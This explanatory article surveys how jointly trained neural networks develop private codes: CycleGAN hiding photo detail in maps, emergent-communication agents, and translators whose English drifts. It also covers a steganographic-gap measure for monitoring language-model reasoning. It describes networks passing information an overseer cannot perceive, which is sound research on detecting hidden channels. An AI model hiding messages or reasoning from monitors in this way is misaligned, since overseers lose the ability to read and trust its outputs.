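# Hidden information channels between jointly trained neural networks

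## Why two networks trained together can develop a private code

A hidden information channel between two neural networks is any feature of one network's output that a second network uses but a person inspecting the output does not perceive or understand. Researchers have documented such channels in image translators, agents that invent their own signals, and networks that teach other networks. In each case, they trained the two networks together, and the pair developed a private way of passing information that nobody had designed.

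A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or words turned into numbers, and outputs other numbers. Training is the search for good weights. The designer defines a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. A program then computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Some systems use a reward, a score that training increases, which amounts to a loss with the sign reversed.

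### Sender, receiver and overseer

Joint training applies this procedure to two networks at once, with a score that depends on both. The sender, f, turns an input x into a message m = f(x). The receiver, g, gets the message but not the input, and must use it to perform a task. In the simplest case, the task is to recover the input, and the score, or loss, is the average distance between g(f(x)) and x. The gradient passes back through the receiver and the message to the sender, so every step adjusts both networks to reduce the same loss. The message may be an image, a string of symbols or a set of training examples. An overseer, which is a person or checking program outside the two networks, inspects the message or the score and is responsible for noticing when something is wrong.

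Designers often add a second term to the loss, a penalty on messages that look out of the ordinary. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *HiDDeN*, built a system of this kind on purpose, in order to hide data in photographs. Their sender took a photograph and a string of bits and returned a photograph, from which the receiver had to read the bits back. The loss had the form

L = L_M + λ_I · L_I + λ_G · L_G

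where L_M measures the errors in the recovered bits, L_I measures how far the pixels moved, and L_G measures how well a third network, trained as a detector, can spot the altered photographs. The two λ values set how much each penalty counts. The trained pair hid 52 bits in every patch of 16 by 16 grey pixels, misread fewer than one bit in 100,000, and left photographs that looked untouched. A loss with a similar structure can do this when nobody wants it to: Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that an image translator had hidden details of aerial photographs inside the maps it made from them.

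### The relabelling argument

Call the mapping from content to signal that sender and receiver share their code. Nothing in a recovery loss favours a code that people can read, and the proof takes one line. Let p be any reversible relabelling of the messages, meaning a rule that swaps messages around without ever merging two of them. Change the sender so that it applies f and then p. Change the receiver so that it first undoes p and then applies g. The new pair's output is

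g(p⁻¹(p(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

for every input x. The relabelling cancels, the loss stays the same to the last decimal, and if the first pair was the best possible then so is the second. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, state the same fact for agents that earn a shared reward by signalling to each other, and add the consequence that matters most here: a sender from one such pair and a receiver from a differently relabelled pair cannot understand each other.

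Suppose a sender has eight concepts to convey (dog, cat, tree and so on) and the eight English words for them. It can give the first concept any of the eight words, the second any of the remaining seven, and so on, which makes 8! = 40,320 codes in which no two concepts share a word. All of them let the receiver recover every concept, but only one is the code an English speaker would use. In 14,833 of the others, more than a third of the total, no word has its English meaning. If each code were equally likely, a receiver from one training run would correctly interpret, on average, one in eight concepts from a sender trained in another run, which is no better than guessing. With 100 words available for the same eight concepts, there are about 7.5 quadrillion equally good codes, so the human code is even rarer.

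*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an even simpler game. Two players each pull one of ten levers without conferring. If they pull the same lever, they score a full point for any of nine interchangeable levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. Agents trained together in the ordinary way settled on one of the nine and scored the full point. When paired with agents from separate training runs, they failed to coordinate at all, because each original pair had settled on its own arbitrary lever.

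The argument also holds for messages that aren't words. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem about models that summarise data as a list of independent numbers, ideally with each number standing for one human-meaningful factor such as an object's position or colour. For any such list, there are infinitely many reversible re-encodings that mix every factor into every number and still fit the observed data equally well. (With two numbers drawn from the same bell curve, rotating the axes is enough.) The theorem concerns a single model learning from unlabelled data rather than two networks communicating, but the same conclusion applies to both. If the encoding is readable, that is because of labels or a bias in the model or the data, not the fit to the data alone.

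### How a code forms without anyone intending it

At the start of training, both networks have random weights and the messages are close to noise. By chance, some feature of the message varies slightly with some feature of the input. The next gradient step makes the receiver rely on that message feature a little more. The sender can then reduce the loss more by making the same feature track the input, so the following steps strengthen the link on the sender's side too. After enough rounds, the chance correlation becomes a convention. Training never compares this convention with anything a person would recognise, and the convention can form without either network having a plan, a wish to deceive or a representation of the overseer.

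Researchers nevertheless use words for human behavior. Chu and colleagues write that their model learned to "cheat" and describe one half of it as "cooperating" with the other. In the older theory of machine teaching, which studies how to choose examples for a learning program, a teacher and student "collude" when they use a prearranged scheme to encode the concept in the choice of examples. "Collusion" in this sense means that two networks score well by using a code that defeats the purpose of the score, regardless of how they developed it.

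### What narrows the choice of code

The relabelling argument shows that different codes can have the same loss. Training can still favour some of these codes over others, in several ways.

A penalty on odd-looking messages rules out only the relabellings that turn an ordinary message into a strange one, because it limits which messages the sender may use but not what each of them means. Differences in the energy that signals require constrain the code more. Bullard and colleagues show that if some signals take more energy than others and some concepts come up more often than others, the best code gives the signals that take the least energy to the most common concepts. When no two signals take the same energy and no two concepts are equally common, only one of the example's 40,320 codes is best. A stranger who knows the energies and frequencies can work out that code, though there is no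 reason for it to be English.

Networks also have tendencies of their own, though the evidence about these is mixed. When Zhu and colleagues gave a detection program their trained model, it told altered photographs from clean ones 98% of the time. They then gave it five other models, identical except for their random starting weights, and tested it on a sixth. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. This result suggests that the code depends largely on the random starting weights.

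Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, found much less privacy. They studied 11 models that hide a whole picture inside another picture, took the receiver from one of them, and applied it without further training to images made by the other ten. A separate vision program then used what the receiver recovered to try to pick the right hidden picture out of a large gallery. On one set of everyday photographs, its first choice was right 65% of the time for the most exposed model and 0.6% for the least exposed. The recovered pictures were poor copies with the covering image still showing through, but receivers from all 11 models could recover something from other models' images, even across quite different designs. This may be because most of the models place the hidden content in the fine detail of the image, though Liu and colleagues regard the precise mechanism as open.

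The two results may seem to conflict because the models hid different amounts of data. Zhu's hid a fifth of a bit per pixel, while Liu's hid an entire picture, which may leave far fewer places to hide it. Neither team tested that explanation. Still, separately trained networks can share more of a code than the bare argument suggests, so an overseer cannot assume that a person could read a signal just because it works on a second network.

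### Who adapts to whom

How much freedom a pair has to invent a code depends on which of the two networks can change.

When both networks adapt to each other, the relabelling argument applies in full, because training can teach the receiver to undo whatever the sender does to the messages.

When a sender is trained with a receiver whose weights are frozen, the receiver can't learn to undo a relabelling of the messages. It still decodes them by the old code, so relabelling raises the loss. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) compared this arrangement with joint training, using a teacher network that picks examples and a student network that guesses the concept behind them. Milli and colleagues point out that a jointly trained pair could just as well convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe. If the student first learns by itself from ordinary examples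 and is then frozen, a giraffe only misleads it, so the teacher has to show dogs. Freezing the student mattered more than its early lessons. When the student had the same lessons but both networks then adapted, the resulting codes were no easier to interpret than those of pairs trained jointly from the beginning. However, freezing the receiver may not prevent hidden signals. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small to see that make a network confidently give the wrong answer. A sender trained for long enough with one frozen receiver may find similar signals, which an overseer would not notice, even though the receiver never adapted to them.

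In the remaining arrangement, the sender keeps what it has learned, while the receiver returns to an earlier state each round and learns again. Each reset erases any convention that exists only because the two networks developed it together, so the signals that survive are those a new receiver learns quickly. These will often be natural signals, but they could also rely on a quirk shared by all receivers of the same design, and Liu's results are a reason to take that possibility seriously. If the receiver returns to the same starting weights every time, the sender can tune its messages to those weights, which it cannot do if each new receiver starts from a different random point. A teacher network rewarded for a student's improvement may work under any of these arrangements, and the choice affects how far the measured improvement can be trusted.

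### Unreadable messages and innocent-looking ones

A private code can get past an overseer in two ways, which call for different responses. The message may be visibly unreadable, such as a giraffe labelled "dog" or a string of symbols with no evident pattern. The overseer can then tell that something is going on, even if not what, and can stop and investigate. Or the message may look like an ordinary map or paragraph but contain hidden information, so the overseer gets no such warning.

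To hide a code, the networks only need an output that can vary in ways the overseer ignores. If a weather forecast has eight equally natural wordings, the choice among them carries three bits, enough to identify any one of eight concepts, and every version is a true and readable forecast. A penalty on strange outputs can therefore backfire, because it removes the codes an overseer would have noticed and leaves the ones that pass. Zhu and colleagues saw a small version of this in their system, which left visible blemishes in the altered photographs when trained without the detector. Training with the detector removed the blemishes but not the hidden bits.

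Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) summarise the classical definition, which requires messages with hidden content to be statistically indistinguishable from harmless ones. Checking this requires knowing what harmless messages look like, and nobody has a trustworthy sample of harmless written reasoning from a language model. Anwar and colleagues argue that appearance is an unreliable guide, since hidden content can look entirely normal and strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

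Their alternative ignores appearance and compares two readers. One is the receiver. The other is an outsider of similar ability who doesn't have the code. Give both the message, measure how much each improves at some task, and subtract:

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − outsider's gain

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the outsider's by 5, the gap is 25 points, meaning the outsider missed five-sixths of the receiver's gain. Measuring this gap requires no evidence of intent, and it detects private codes in general, whether the message is gibberish or an innocent-looking map with hidden data. The result also depends heavily on the choice of outsider, because a reader less capable than the receiver will produce a gap even when the message is in plain English.

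## An image translator that hides the photograph inside the map

CycleGAN, an image translator that hid details of aerial photographs inside maps, is the earliest documented case of a private code inside an innocent-looking message. Chu and colleagues presented the finding at a 2017 workshop called "Machine Deception", and later researchers credit them with discovering it.

### How CycleGAN works

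*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for translating images when no matched examples are available. For instance, it can learn to turn horses into zebras from separate sets of horse and zebra pictures, even if no horse picture corresponds to a particular zebra picture.

The photo-and-map version trains four networks together. A generator F turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and a second generator G turns a map y into a photograph G(y). One discriminator learns to tell real maps from F's output, and another learns to tell real photographs from G's output. Each generator's loss falls when its discriminator makes mistakes.

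The discriminators push F to produce something that looks like a map, but not a map of the right place. F could answer every photograph with a flawless map of some other town. To narrow this down, Zhu and Park's team added the cycle-consistency loss, a penalty for failing to recover the original after translating it to the other form and back:

L_cyc = average of |G(F(x)) − x| + average of |F(G(y)) − y|

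The first term covers translation from photograph to map and back, and the second covers translation from map to photograph and back. The full loss is the sum of the losses from the two discriminators and 10 times L_cyc.

On the first of these trips, F is the sender, the map is the message and G is the receiver. The map discriminator is an overseer, as is anyone who looks at the map. The loss has nearly the same structure as that of HiDDeN, which was designed to hide data in photographs.

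The relabelling argument applies here too, because the loss would stay the same if F swapped the maps of different towns in some fixed way and G undid the swap. In practice, CycleGAN's maps usually resemble the place in the photograph, probably because networks of this design learn to leave shapes where they are more easily than they learn to move them.

### Why the photograph cannot honestly come back

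A map omits details such as the colour of roofs and the position of trees, so many different photographs fit the same map. G could not reliably reproduce those details using only what the map visibly shows.

Suppose that a roof pixel in the photographs is equally often dark (brightness 50 on a scale from 0 to 255) and light (brightness 200), and that the map draws both in the same grey. Any value G outputs between 50 and 200 will be wrong by 75 levels on average. If F makes the grey one level brighter whenever the roof is light, G can learn to read that difference, and the error drops to zero. No person will notice a change of one level, and it gives the discriminator little basis for rejecting the map. The loss weights the reduction in error tenfold, which is enough for gradient descent to start building a code.

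### What the maps contained

Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. They then translated a photograph from outside the training set into a map and translated the map back, which gave an image nearly identical to the original. The photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. On the map the roof was a plain grey patch, but the dots reappeared in the right places in the reconstruction. The researchers saw the same thing with nearly every photograph they tried, and with CycleGANs trained on other kinds of image.

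Chu and colleagues applied adaptive histogram equalisation, which stretches the contrast within each small neighbourhood of an image, to the generated map. This revealed a fine texture in areas that had looked empty, including the grey patch. They gave a real map the same treatment for comparison and concluded that the generated one contained an extra signal.

To learn what kind of signal it was, they added random noise z to the generated map and measured how far the reconstruction moved:

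V = average of |G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))|

Averaged over 50 photographs, V was close to its maximum once the noise reached a standard deviation of about 3/256, or three brightness levels, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail to save space, destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels get brighter or darker together, had little effect. G therefore relied mostly on faint variation from one pixel to the next, and much less on the broad areas of colour that a person would see as the map.

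The dots on the roof make hidden information the natural explanation. V alone would not prove that anything was hidden, because a network can be oversensitive to noise without decoding a message.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether separate pieces of hidden content interfere with each other. They added a tree to a grass field in one copy of a photograph and put the tree somewhere else in another copy. Each edit changed the map slightly. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees without unexpected artefacts. Scaling one change up or down altered the reconstruction almost in proportion. The code is therefore close to linear for small signals.

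In other ways the code is hard to read. The change that encoded one tree spread far beyond the tree's location, although G still drew the tree after the researchers masked out the distant pixels. Adding the same change to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree and sometimes produced artefacts instead, so an overseer could not compile a dictionary in which one pattern always means "tree".

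### A generator of adversarial examples

In their next experiment, Chu and colleagues did not use F. They chose a target photograph x*, started from an arbitrary map y, and used gradient descent to adjust y's pixels to minimise |G(y) − x*|. For virtually any starting map, an adjustment too faint to change how the map looked was enough to make G output the chosen photograph, even if it showed a different place.

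The adjusted map is an adversarial example. An attacker normally searches for these inputs one at a time. The cycle-consistency loss has the same form as the attacker's objective, but training optimizes the weights of F so that it produces a suitable map for every photograph. Chu and colleagues therefore describe CycleGAN's training as a continual adversarial attack on G.

The attack is unusual because training adjusts the target as well. In an ordinary attack, the target network has fixed weights or has been trained to resist. Here, G's loss falls when F's faint signals work better, so training makes G easier to steer. Chu and colleagues report that the change needed for a convincing adversarial map shrank as training went on, and they take this as a sign that G's training helps the attack. The evidence is thin because they give no figures and no comparison with a map-to-photograph network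 trained without the cycle loss. Some of the shrinkage could therefore come from G growing more sensitive in general. They do point out that earlier attacks on variational autoencoders, another family of image generators, required noticeable changes to the input, so not all image generators are extremely sensitive.

### How much a map could hold

Chu and colleagues did not measure the size of the hidden message, but an upper bound for a simple code is easy to calculate. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. If F hides one bit in each value by choosing between two neighbouring brightness levels, the map can carry 196,608 bits, or 24 kilobytes. The raw photograph takes eight times as much, but ordinary compression can fit a good likeness of a photograph that size into 24 kilobytes.

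CycleGAN probably used far less capacity than this bound allows, because nothing suggests that it stored separate information in every value. At HiDDeN's rate, a grey image of 256 by 256 pixels would hold 13,312 bits. But the bound assumes that each value has only two usable levels, and during training G receives F's output as unrounded numbers, which can carry finer distinctions than a saved image file.

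*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI systems, retells the case as an example of collusion in which the generator hides "a full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph. That claim is stronger than the experiments support. The dots show that some fine detail travels through the map, but not how much of the reconstruction comes from the hidden signal and how much G fills in from what it learned in training about how aerial photographs usually look.

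### Hiding where an honest round trip was possible

Chu and colleagues attribute the hiding to the fact that a photograph contains more information than a map, so the translator has to put the extra information somewhere. Two later studies suggest that this difference makes hiding worse, but that hiding can occur without it.

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, used CycleGAN to turn masks, simple pictures marking where each cell nucleus should be, into realistic microscope images. An image can easily show every nucleus in its mask, so the second generator, which turns images back into masks, could work from visible content alone. Yet in one severe case the generated image visibly contained a single nucleus, and the second generator still recovered the whole mask almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues suggest that this happened because the discriminator checks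 only whether an image looks real. An image with nuclei missing looks about as real as a complete one, so training did not reward the network for drawing them visibly.

In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) tested CycleGAN on replacing one computer-generated actor with another in the same pose and against the same background, a task where each input has exactly one correct output. The model was still highly sensitive to faint noise. As with V, this sensitivity is only indirect evidence of hiding, but the translations also became more accurate when the team trained the model so that faint signals were useless.

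Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to turn frames from a driving game into label maps, which show each type of object in its own colour. In one frame, the model labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet translating the map back restored the car perfectly. Zhu and Park's team had added the cycle loss to keep translations faithful, but when the faint signal carries the content, the loss is equally low whether the visible labels are right or wrong. Bashkirova's team also found hidden signals in two other translators, UNIT and MUNIT (the latter with a cycle loss added).

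### Drowning the signal or filtering it out

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to F's output before passing it to G. Bashkirova and colleagues did this, changing the loss to |G(F(x) + noise) − x|. The noise destroys a faint code, so producing one no longer reduces the loss. On the actor task, the average squared error of the translation fell from 32.5 to 22.2, and the model's sensitivity to noise fell from 6.5 to 1.1 on the team's scale.

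They also tried an extra discriminator that receives a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and learns to identify the reconstruction. This reduced the error to 23.6 and the sensitivity to 2.4. It is less clear why this helps, because a perfect reconstruction made from hidden information would also fool this discriminator. The team tested what remained hidden by replacing each pixel of a generated label map with the nearest colour from the official palette, which removes faint variation but keeps the labels, and then reconstructing the photograph from the result. The model with the extra discriminator relied more on the labels than plain CycleGAN did, but it still tended to hide the road markings.

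Noise makes hiding harder but doesn't rule it out, since F can make its signal stronger or more repetitive, up to the point where the discriminator detects it. Noise can also disrupt training, as Utz and colleagues found when they compared it with two gentler treatments. One was a frozen network trained to remove noise from images. The other was their own filter, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and sets the finest half to zero. They applied the filter only to the images used for the cycle loss, so the discriminators still received the unfiltered output.

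For each method they generated a set of artificial images, trained a separate nucleus-finding program on them, and tested that program on real microscope images. Precision is the percentage of detected nuclei that were real, recall is the percentage of real nuclei detected, and F1 combines the two. The last column gives F1 under a stricter rule for how much a detected nucleus must overlap the real one. All figures are averages over three runs.

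| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, strict overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Frequency filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |
| Denoising network | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| Added noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |

The filter and the denoising network score about the same under the looser rule, but the filter scores higher under the strict one and needs much less computation. After training with the denoising network, Utz and colleagues still found nuclei in the recovered masks that were absent from the images, so some hiding had survived. They found none after training with the filter. The noise results varied so much between runs (the F1 of 50.3 has a standard deviation of 37) that the average is not very informative. On a second, more uniform set of images, where there was less hiding initially, the filter raised F1 by only 2 points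 under the looser rule and by 8.4 under the strict one.

The filter removes real fine detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei, along with the hidden signal. That hardly matters for recovering a mask, but it would matter for a task that depends on texture. Even with the filter, the generated images still differed from the input masks. The output masks now matched the images, though, so Utz and colleagues used those as the labels for their training set.

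### Giving the detail an open route

Other designers have tried to remove the reason for hiding information. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) deals with programs that change one feature of a face, for example by adding glasses. A single network makes and reverses the edit, and a cycle loss compares the result with the original. When an existing editor called StarGAN added glasses to a face, the wrinkles and moles disappeared, but nearly all of them came back when it removed the glasses.

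To isolate the hidden part, Gao and colleagues instructed the editor to change nothing. The output should have matched the original photograph, but it lacked much of the detail in the hair and skin. A second request for no change restored that detail, so the difference between the two outputs showed what the first had hidden. They also found that when they gave the editor an already edited face and a new instruction, it tended to return the original photograph instead of applying the instruction.

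Flipping the image, rotating it or changing its colours between the two passes did not stop the hiding. Adding noise reduced it, but the resulting faces lacked fine detail. HifaFace addresses this by separating fine detail from the smooth parts of the image inside the network and sending it directly to the network's last layers. Wrinkles then appear visibly in the edited face, so hiding them is unnecessary. An additional discriminator examines only the fine detail. The average difference between the two "no change" outputs was 0.021 with the full design, 0.049 without the direct route and 0.057 without the extra discriminator.

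This works for faces because the edited picture should keep the wrinkles, but a map should not show the dots on a roof, so sending them straight into the map would spoil it. For such cases, Chu and colleagues had proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to carry the extra detail openly, but they left the idea for later work.

In *StegoGAN* (2024), Wu, Chen and colleagues built something similar to address a different fault. Maps contain place names that aerial photographs lack. The discriminator treats maps without names as fake, so a generator that turns photographs into maps learns to print names that correspond to nothing. In medical images, the same pressure can add a tumour to a healthy brain scan. When CycleGAN translates a map into a photograph and back, it hides the real names in the photograph so that it can recover them.

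StegoGAN makes the hidden content explicit. As the system translates a map into a photograph, a small additional network scores each piece of the internal representation from 0 (it has a counterpart in photographs) to 1 (it has none). Only the part with a counterpart goes into the photograph. The rest goes directly to the receiver, and a little noise added to the photograph destroys any hidden copy. When the system translates photographs into maps during training, it receives this leftover material from a real map, so it can satisfy the discriminator without making up names. After training, it translates photographs without the leftover material, and the resulting maps have no names.

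On a French dataset of photographs and maps, 66.1% of StegoGAN's pixels were within a tight tolerance of the correct colour, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best competitor. On scans of healthy brains, StegoGAN marked 1.1 pixels in every 10,000 as tumour, while CycleGAN marked 21.9.

Without a limit, everything would flow through the open channel, so Wu and colleagues penalise the scoring network for sending too much that way. When they removed this penalty in a test on Google maps, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better) rose from 77 to 271. Someone has to tune the penalty, and deciding what "has no counterpart" is partly a matter of judgement. An open channel is easier to inspect than a hidden one, but it may still carry things the designer didn't intend. In the version they used for the French maps, only about a quarter of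 what the network flagged was text, and versions that flagged text more precisely produced less accurate maps.

Another option is to drop the part of the cycle loss that causes the problem, the trip from photograph to map and back, and keep only the reverse trip, as some later systems do. But Zhu and colleagues, who designed CycleGAN, had tested a cycle loss in one direction only and found that it did not constrain the training enough. Other systems replace the round trip with a different kind of loss. This removes the incentive to hide information, but invented content still appears. In Wu's test, one such system, CUT, marked 17.0 pixels in 10,000 as tumour.

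### Current image translators

Cycle-consistency is still in use. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) describes CycleGAN and its loss in a study of medical images, and *CycleDiff* (2025) applies cyclic translation to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The hiding experiments described above all used the older GAN design, so they don't show whether a diffusion model hides information in the same way or to the same extent. Wu and colleagues expect their method could be adapted to diffusion models with a cycle loss, though they describe unpaired translation with such models as a young field with its own difficulties. The incentive to hide information comes from the round trip, which diffusion models can also use and which also appears in systems whose intermediate message is text.

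## Agents that invent their own signals

CycleGAN's private code developed inside a map, which already had a visible meaning. Researchers who study emergent communication instead give two networks a list of symbols that initially mean nothing and a task that requires them to share information. They then study what the symbols come to stand for.

### The referential game

The standard test is the referential game, which descends from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In a 2017 version by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, two networks, a speaker and a listener, receive the same two photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. The speaker is told which photograph is the target and sends one symbol from a fixed list. The listener receives the photographs in random order and uses the symbol to choose one. If it chooses the target, both networks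 receive a reward of 1.

A symbol cannot change by a tiny amount, as a pixel can, so the gradient has no direct path from the listener back to the speaker. Most of these experiments therefore use REINFORCE, a method of learning by trial and error. Each network chooses at random according to its current probabilities. A positive reward makes the same choice more likely next time, and a negative reward makes it less likely. If a speaker sees input x, sends message m and earns reward R, the adjustment to its weights is proportional to

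R × gradient of log π(m | x)

where π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker sends m. Only the reward links the two networks, and it depends on the listener's final choice, whatever m was.

A game with two objects and two symbols is enough to show how a code forms. Suppose the speaker sends symbol 1 for a beaver with probability ½ + a, and for a bayonet with probability ½ − a. The listener chooses the beaver with probability ½ + b after symbol 1, and ½ − b after symbol 2. Their chance of success is

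(½ + a)(½ + b) + (½ − a)(½ − b) = ½ + 2ab

When a and b are zero, the symbols carry no information and the pair succeeds half the time. The chance of success changes at a rate of 2b as a increases and 2a as b increases, so if either network leans one way by chance, training moves the other in the same direction. If they lean in opposite directions, both end up following the one that leans more. Training ends at one of two perfect codes, either a = b = ½, where symbol 1 means "beaver", or a = b = −½, where it means "bayonet".

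### Three codes with the same perfect score

By 2017, several teams had reported that agents playing such games developed languages that people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined how much this depended on the rules of the game.

Their game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. The answerer sees one object. The questioner doesn't see it, but has to find out two of its properties, such as its colour and shape. In each of two rounds, the questioner sends a symbol and the answerer sends one back. The questioner then names the two properties. Each agent gains 1 point if both answers are right and loses 10 points otherwise.

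Kottur and colleagues trained pairs of agents on 80% of the objects under three sets of rules and tested them on the rest. The last two columns show how often the questioner correctly named both properties, or at least one, of a test object. Guessing would give about 6% and 44%.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Training objects | New objects, both right | New objects, at least one right |
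|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the pair hardly used the questions. Instead, the answerer's two replies together formed a code for the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The questioner only had to look up the code and report the properties in its task. This method fails for new objects because they have no code.

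The agents developed their own code under the second set of rules, although those rules seem suited to a human-like one, with one question symbol for each kind of property and one answer symbol for each of the 12 values. The questioner's first symbol identified the whole task, so its second question was unnecessary. The answerer's two replies together identified one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so the second reply had no meaning without the first. The same symbol meant different things in different rounds and tasks.

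In the third version, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's symbols to four and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could no longer tell the first round from the second, so its reply could depend only on the object and the current question. The symbols then took on stable meanings. The questioner used Y to ask for the shape, X for the colour and Z for the style, and a reply of 1 to X always meant blue.

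This code is still arbitrary, but a person could learn it from a dictionary with 15 entries. Chu and colleagues found nothing this regular in CycleGAN's maps. The test set was small (78 cases, from about 13 objects with six tasks each), but the difference between 20 correct answers and 58 is too large to dismiss. It is less clear how to apply such restrictions elsewhere. Milli and colleagues point out that there is no obvious equivalent of a limited vocabulary when the messages are training examples.

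The reward depends only on the questioner's final answer, so all three codes could earn perfect scores in training, in line with the relabelling argument. An overseer who sees only that score cannot tell whether a symbol means "blue" or is half of a catalogue number. Scores on new objects can show whether a code has reusable parts, but not what those parts mean.

### Symbols that also work on noise

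When agents communicate about photographs, a symbol that seems to name a kind of object may instead refer to fine details of the picture. For example, a speaker might send symbol 7 whenever the target is a beaver without using 7 to mean "beaver". Lazaridou's team found inconclusive evidence that symbols stood for kinds of object in the original game, so they designed a harder one in which the speaker and listener see different photographs of the same two kinds of object. The speaker can't refer to fine details of a picture that the listener never sees, so it should have to signal the kind of object. Early results suggested that it did.

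In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt both games with photographs of 463 kinds of object. A pretrained image classifier turned each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar lists for similar things, and the agents received these lists. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each game. In the original game, 96 pairs learned to communicate, but only 19 did in the harder one.

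To find out how the agents represented the photographs internally, the researchers calculated how similar any two photographs were inside the speaker, inside the listener and in the original lists. They then correlated these three sets of similarities, where 1 means a perfect match. In the pairs of agents that succeeded at the original game, the correlation between speaker and listener was almost perfect (0.98), but each had a much lower correlation with the original lists (0.33). In the four pairs that failed, the correlation between speaker and listener was lower (0.39), and the speaker stayed closer to the lists (0.58).

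Some of the changes make no sense to a person. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original lists but −0.27 inside the speaker. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

Finally, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the lists with random numbers. Pairs trained on the original game still found the target 95% of the time, and pairs trained on the harder game 87%, where guessing would give 50%. When they swapped which of two random inputs was the target, the speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbols therefore seem to express a comparison, such as "the one with more of this", rather than name an object.

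Success on noise proves that the code can work without recognisable objects, but not that it ignores objects when they are present. Pairs trained on the harder game scored 83% when the speaker and listener saw different photographs, so their symbols must have tracked something shared by different pictures of the same kind of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents extracted no information about concepts may be too strong for that game. The experiment is also limited as evidence about vision. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that when a fixed classifier prepares the images, the results concern how the code relates to that classifier's output, not how agents learn to see.

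### English that decays between two translators

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, tested whether agents still develop private codes when they start with a human language. They used two translators that communicate in English. The first translates French into English, and the second translates that English into German. Each learned its language pair separately from translated talks. Lee and colleagues then trained the two together on photograph captions in French and German.

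During joint training, the second translator learned to produce the correct German from whatever English it received. The first translator's reward was the log probability that the second assigned to the correct German. Neither translator's score depended on whether the English was right.

Lee and colleagues measured both stages with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing short sequences of its words with a human translation. The figures for joint training are averages over three runs.

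| Training on the captions | English in the middle | German at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second translator only, first frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, rewarded for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with a picture reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a fluency reward | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| Both, with fluency and picture rewards | 24.75 | 28.08 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points, but the English score fell by more than half, a decay called language drift. Training the second translator alone added 6.1 points and left the English unchanged, so about three-quarters of the gain did not require drift. Training the first translator too added another 2.1 points, not much more than the variation between runs.

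One pair of translators used "punk" to mean "child". Of the 35 held-out captions whose correct English contained "child", the first translator wrote "punk" in 15. In the examples Lee and colleagues show, the second translator turned "punk" into "kind", the German for "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two English words, so the new meaning must have arisen during joint training. In another caption, the first translator's English left out "man" and repeated "table" many times, yet the German correctly mentioned a man.

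Lee and colleagues first added a fluency reward to counter the drift. A separate language model scored how plausible each message was as English, and the first translator got a higher reward for higher-scoring messages. This restored much of the English score, but a fluency reward doesn't tie words to their usual meanings. In their example, the pair could use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion.

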